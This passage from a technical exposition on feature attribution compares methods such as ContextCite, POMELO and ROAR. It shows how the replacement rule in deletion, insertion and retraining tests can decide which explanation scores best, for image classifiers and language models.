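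ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and co-authors published in 2024, combines this score with LIME's basic method. It deletes random sets of sentences or other units from the documents in a prompt and fits a sparse linear model to the log-odds of the original answer.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the same kind of score but replace a token instead of deleting it. If r is the answer and p the prompt, the attribution of the token at position μ is

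A_μ = log [ Pr(r given p) / Pr(r given p without the token at μ) ].

The denominator averages the answer's probability over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token in that position. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris" has a probability of 0.9. If averaging over alternatives to "France" lowers this to 0.05, the attribution for "France" is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. If averaging over alternatives to "capital" lowers it only to 0.6, the attribution for "capital" is about 0.4.

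Shilpika and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free, but it depends on a replacement rule, which is to draw conditionally from the model's own distribution. If the other words imply the missing one, the average restores it, just as in-painting restores an ear. Evaluating the formula exactly also takes a lot of computing power. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt requires 1.6 million versions of the prompt. The evaluation covered eight models but only seven prompts.

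Both methods need token probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues note that these are easy to obtain when the model runs on the analyst's own computer but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. An analyst who sees only the output text has to generate new answers and decide how to score them, for example by whether they still state a particular fact or by their similarity to the original answer.

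Scoring a language model's output by the probability of a fixed answer can give different attributions from scoring whether the output is correct. Suppose a prompt whose correct answer is "Paris" includes the instruction "answer in one word". Deleting the instruction makes the exact answer "Paris" less probable, because the model may now write a full sentence. The instruction therefore gets a large attribution under the fixed-answer score, but almost none under a score for naming the right city.

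### What a query costs

Scoring a fixed answer takes one pass through the model, because all its tokens are known in advance. Generating a new answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 sequential steps. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 100 altered versions, scoring a fixed 200-token answer processes about 220,000 tokens. Generating 20 answers for each version takes 2,000 calls, which process four million prompt tokens and produce another 400,000.

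If half of 20 answers state the fact in question, the estimated share has a standard error of about 0.11, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would be hard to notice. A regression is more precise because it pools the answers from all the altered prompts. If each sentence is present in half of the 2,000 calls, the standard error of its effect is only about 0.02. For a fixed number of calls, generating one answer for each of 2,000 random versions therefore makes more sense than generating 20 answers for each of 100.

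Masking larger units reduces the computation further. The example question in a study by Qin and colleagues has 13 words, including the answer options, so there are 8,192 possible masks for each prompt format. They suggest merging related words into phrases or leaving uninformative words in place. They also point to SPEX (2025) and ProxySPEX (2026), which avoid an exhaustive search by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

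### Words, sentences or passages

The unit of text that is perturbed also determines what an attribution means. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, argue that single tokens are too ambiguous and that a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, but it can remove information that later sentences depend on, for example if the next sentence begins with "She" and the deleted one said who she was.

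Retrieved passages, which a search system adds to the prompt before the model answers, are larger still. Deleting a whole passage breaks fewer references, but the passage's attribution doesn't show which of its statements mattered. Passages also often repeat one another. If two give the same date, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so each appears irrelevant, like the guarantor and the deposit in the earlier loan example. A method has to delete both together in some of its queries to detect that the answer depends on them.

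### Attribution without altered prompts

Rezaee and colleagues avoid most of these queries by training two smaller networks on a language model's ordinary prompts and answers. The first is an energy-based model, which gives each prompt and answer a number, called the energy, that is low when the two belong together. It learns from real pairs and from false ones, such as part of a prompt paired with part of the answer to another prompt, or with an answer written by a person or a different language model.

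The second network selects the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence of the answer. Its training minimises

E(selected sentences, target) − E(other sentences, target) + λ·(amount selected),

where E is the energy and the last term favours short selections. The selected sentences should fit the target well and the rest should fit it badly. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through this second network and no calls to the language model.

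Rezaee and colleagues tested the method on conversational answers and short biographies from three language models, and report attributions competitive with those of other methods. They describe the approach as observational, not causal. For example, if two prompt sentences state the same birth year, the energy model can learn that both fit the answer. But ordinary prompts and answers may not show whether the language model would still give that year if one of those sentences were removed, and only altered prompts can determine this. Training can include an optional step that sends shortened prompts to the language model at intervals, but they found this unnecessary on standard benchmarks.

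## Testing explanations by removing features

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real flood map or a chatbot's answer, so researchers usually test an explanation by removing features as well. In a deletion test, an analyst removes features one at a time, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation ranks the features well, the output falls quickly, so a small area under the output curve is a good score. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. The output should rise quickly, so a large area is good.

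Restoring the k most important of d features gives the same input as removing the d − k least important ones. As *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out, an insertion test is therefore a deletion test that starts with the least important features. Both tests need a rule for replacing removed features, as the explanation did.

### How the test's replacement rule can decide the winner

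Suppose a bank gives applicants half a point per thousand of income plus two points per year in the job. An applicant with an income of 60,000 and ten years in her job scores 50. Explanation A ranks income first, and explanation B ranks years in the job first. An analyst tests both explanations, once by replacing features with zeros and once by replacing them with the average customer's values, an income of 40,000 and three years in the job.

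| Explanation | Outputs with zeros | Area | Outputs with averages | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: income, then years | 50, 20, 0 | 22.5 | 50, 40, 26 | 39 |
| B: years, then income | 50, 30, 0 | 27.5 | 50, 36, 26 | 37 |

A wins the first deletion test and B wins the second. Insertion tests pick the same winners.

Both explanations are correct. A ranks the features by their baseline Shapley values with a reference of zero, which are 30 for income and 20 for years. B uses the same method with the average customer as the reference, which gives 10 for income and 14 for years. In a linear model, removing feature i lowers the output by w_i·(x_i − r_i), where w_i is the feature's weight, x_i is its original value, and r_i is its replacement value. This is also the feature's baseline Shapley value for the same reference, so an explanation that uses the same reference as the test always gets the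 best possible score.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for images. RISE, occlusion and integrated gradients get the best deletion score for a linear model when the test replaces pixels with zeros. If the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, saliency and SmoothGrad, which use only gradients, score best. Picard and colleagues then scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 image classifier, using 11 replacement rules that included single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking varied widely with the rule.

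The insertion ranking was steadier but not necessarily more reliable. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from more familiar images. An insertion test starts with only replacement values, so methods score well if they quickly restore an image the network can handle. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason. It adds that sharp attribution maps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion.

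The model k = 10·x1 + 40·x1·(1 − x2) shows how much an unrealistic input can distort the insertion score. For the input (1,1) and the reference (0,0), x1 has a baseline value of 30 and x2 has −20, so the insertion test restores x1 first. The outputs are 0, 50 and 10, which give an area under the curve of 27.5, although the applicant scores only 10. The model f = 10·x1 gives every real applicant the same score as k, but its area is 7.5. The difference comes entirely from the impossible record (1,0), where k outputs 50 and f outputs 10.

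Picard and colleagues wanted a rule for replacing pixels that would remove information without making the image unfamiliar to the network, but none of the existing rules they tested did both. In-painting can restore the evidence that was removed. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a deletion test removes the snow first, and the in-painter puts it back.

One alternative is to compute an image for each network that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the image gives the network no evidence for any class. This gave a better trade-off than the other rules. However, the method requires access to the network's internals, and the search may not find the best image. The image is also a particular reference, so using it could favour explanations that use the same one.

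### POMELO and the circularity problem

In the loan example, each explanation scored best on the test that removed features the same way the explanation did. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) reports the same pattern for LIME with a generative sampler.

Their method changes the whole image at once instead of replacing selected segments. One version uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a numerical code z and can convert any code back into an image. It mixes the original code with a random one, z*:

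new code = (1 − λ)·z + λ·z*,

where λ is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Another version uses a diffusion model, which turns the image into noise and reconstructs it with small random deviations.

Since every segment now changes to some degree, LIME's ones and zeros no longer fit. POMELO instead gives segment i the value

r_i = 1 − (change in segment i) / (largest possible change),

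and fits LIME's weighted linear model to these values.

Ademi and colleagues tested POMELO on a network that classifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities with 91% accuracy. Each explanation used 800 altered images. To measure how unusual these were, they compared the network's internal representation of each image with those of the training images. A higher score means a more unusual image:

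| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 413 |
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| In-painted segments | 418 |
| Segments in their own average colour | 423 |
| Blurred segments | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
| Pictures from an unrelated dataset | 640 |
| Black segments | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

The generated faces were about as familiar to the network as real ones. Average colours scored almost as well, even though they can leave much of the original evidence in place, so a low score does not show that a rule removes any evidence. Black was also a poor choice because it pushed the network's predictions towards black hair.

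POMELO's explanations, especially those from the flow, overlapped more with regions that people had marked as hair. This overlap is evidence that the explanations match human expectations, but not that they describe the network. If every blond person in the data had blue eyes, the sampler would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both even if the network used only the hair. Ademi and colleagues consider this useful for finding misleading correlations in the data.

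Ademi and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests with five replacements: black, grey, average colours, blur and in-painting. Explanations scored best when the test used the same replacement that had produced them. The researchers therefore hesitate to draw firm conclusions from these scores and call for new measures. They also argue for using in-painting in the tests because it captures interactions between features, but that choice would favour explanations like their own.

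For another common measure, infidelity, the circularity follows from the mathematics. Infidelity is the average of

(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

over random changes I to the input. It compares the change in output that the attributions φ predict with the actual change. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that the attributions with the lowest infidelity are the least-squares fit to those same changes. A LIME-style regression on the test's own perturbations is therefore unbeatable by this measure.

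A test that replaces features by the same rule as the explainer can still detect a ranking that is wrong because of too few queries or a summary that misses interactions between features, but it cannot show that the rule was a good choice.

### Retraining after removal

One way to stop unfamiliar inputs from affecting the score is to train a new model on inputs with features missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

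1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the explanation found the informative pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting.

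The ROAR experiments show that testing without retraining can be very misleading. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of complete ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy dropped to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from missing information. Under ROAR, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

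ROAR can reject a correct explanation, though. Suppose f = 10·x1 and the columns x1 and x2 are always equal. An explanation that attributes the output entirely to x1 is correct. But if the analyst removes x1 and retrains, the new model uses x2 and predicts just as well, so the explanation seems to have identified nothing important. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, and recommend testing several levels of removal. Those tests would show that the two columns matter together, but not which one f uses. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model.

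The pattern of missing pixels can also reveal the class. If an explainer always marks the left side of cat photographs and the right side of dog photographs, the new network can learn the class from the position of the gap. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns about such cues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, so the blurriness of an attribution map can affect its score. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since every explainer and level of removal needs its own training runs.

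### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a task where they know which features matter, as in the outlier experiment described earlier. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the outcome, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. With ROAR's retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

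For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which researchers plant a misleading cue in the training data, such as a word that signals the label. They check that the trained model relies on the cue, then see whether explainers rank it near the top. The check is needed because an explainer should rank the cue highly only if the model uses it.

A method that finds a planted word may still miss a subtler cue. Even when researchers build the task themselves, they can still disagree about which attribution is correct. If the features are correlated, they must decide whether a feature the model does not use should get credit for the information it carries, and that decision can determine which method scores best. Using independent features avoids the decision, but then the task cannot test how a method handles correlation.

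### Controlling how many words remain

A further problem with language models is that a test can remove more text for one explanation than for another. Zhao and Shan's 2024 tests convert attributions to a scale from 0 to 1 and use each word's score as its chance of staying in the prompt. They replace the numerical representation of each removed word with zeros. The sufficiency test keeps the high-scoring words and checks whether the model's next-word predictions stay close to the original. The comprehensiveness test removes those words and checks whether the predictions change.

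Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the sufficiency test unfairly favored explainers with higher average scores because it kept more of the text for them. On film reviews, the expected number of remaining words ranged from 8 for one explainer to 80 for random scores. The random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, better than six of the seven explainers compared.

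Their correction raises every score s_i to a power α, chosen so that the average chance of staying equals a target π:

(1/m)·Σ s_i^α = π,

where m is the number of words. Suppose one explainer gives two words scores of 0.81 and 0.09, and another gives both 0.6. The first keeps 0.9 words on average and the second 1.2. With α = 0.5, the first explainer's scores become 0.9 and 0.3, so both keep 1.2 words. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

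Huang and Chan compared eight explainers and random scores on five datasets, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. No explainer was clearly best for sufficiency. Their own explainer, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is weak evidence that it is better. On one model it led by only 0.520 to 0.517. On the other it led by 0.919 to 0.887, but without the BoolQ dataset another explainer would have led by 0.568 to 0.550. Huang and Chan also say that they designed Grad-ELLM to produce the kind of calibrated scores that do well on these tests.

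Most explainers beat random scores only when more than about half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context or the explainers ranked the words badly.

The correction equalises the expected number of words but not the information in them, since it counts "not" and "the" equally. The test still replaces words with zeros, so it can still give the model unfamiliar inputs, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. Analysts who can only send text to a model can't run the test.

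### Do explanations help people decide?

None of these scores measures whether an explanation helps anyone. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested eight Shapley variants in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud.

For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short written reasons. They could also look up the raw data. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. They did not know which of the eight variants they were seeing, and the display was the same for all of them.

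The table gives odds ratios for the variants. The ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation, while those for confidence and accuracy are relative to no explanation. If people found the average explanation clear half the time, a ratio of 1.52 would mean they found that variant clear about 60% of the time, and a ratio of 0.57 would mean about 36%.

| Replacement for removed features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
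|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform random values | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal draws | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Independent draws | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional draws | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual values, which lead to a target output | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants rated explanations clearest when removed features were replaced with independent draws, a variant the paper calls "joint-marginal" although it draws each feature separately. Its lead over the counterfactual and conditional variants was small compared with the statistical error. Replacing features with zeros scored best in a deletion test but got the worst rating for clarity. Neither deletion scores nor the other standard measures predicted which explanations people would find clear.

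A clarity rating measures whether people felt they understood the display, not whether the attributions are right or whether people understood what the method had compared. People could not have seen from the screen that the top-rated variant relied on impossible combinations.

No variant detectably improved accuracy, but averages, conditional draws and counterfactual values made people significantly more confident. The paper warns that such explanations may encourage people to trust a model too much. However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for conditional draws runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.4, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. The study included only five professionals, so it provides little evidence about experienced analysts.

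### What a report of an attribution should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that reports attributions. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to the bank's loan model.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training and the output explained | The bank's current model; the score from 0 to 100 |
| 2 | The features, any grouping and any changes made for display | Four columns, ungrouped; signed values |
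| 3 | The reference or baseline | 1,000 past applicants |
| 4 | The value function or perturbation distribution | Joint marginal draws |
| 5 | The choice of coalitions, path or samples | All 16 coalitions |
| 6 | The axioms that hold and those that do not | Efficiency holds: the attributions add up to the score minus the average |
| 7 | Approximations, random seeds and uncertainty | The seed used to choose the 1,000 applicants, and how much another choice changes the result |
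| 8 | Sanity checks | Whether attributions change when the model's weights are random or its training labels are shuffled |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability | A deletion score, and the largest change in the attributions after a small change in the input |
| 10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | Age and years in the job are correlated, so some queries are impossible |

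The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. An outside auditor can't complete all of it because the sanity checks require access to the model's weights or its training, and a company may not disclose how it trained the model.

Item 9 should also include the test's replacement rule, because a deletion score means little without it. In one of their own examples, Sarpong and Commey explain a credit model by replacing features with values from 1,000 training records, then report an infidelity of 0.012 under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The test therefore measures responses to small changes, even though the explanation is based on replacements that can be large.
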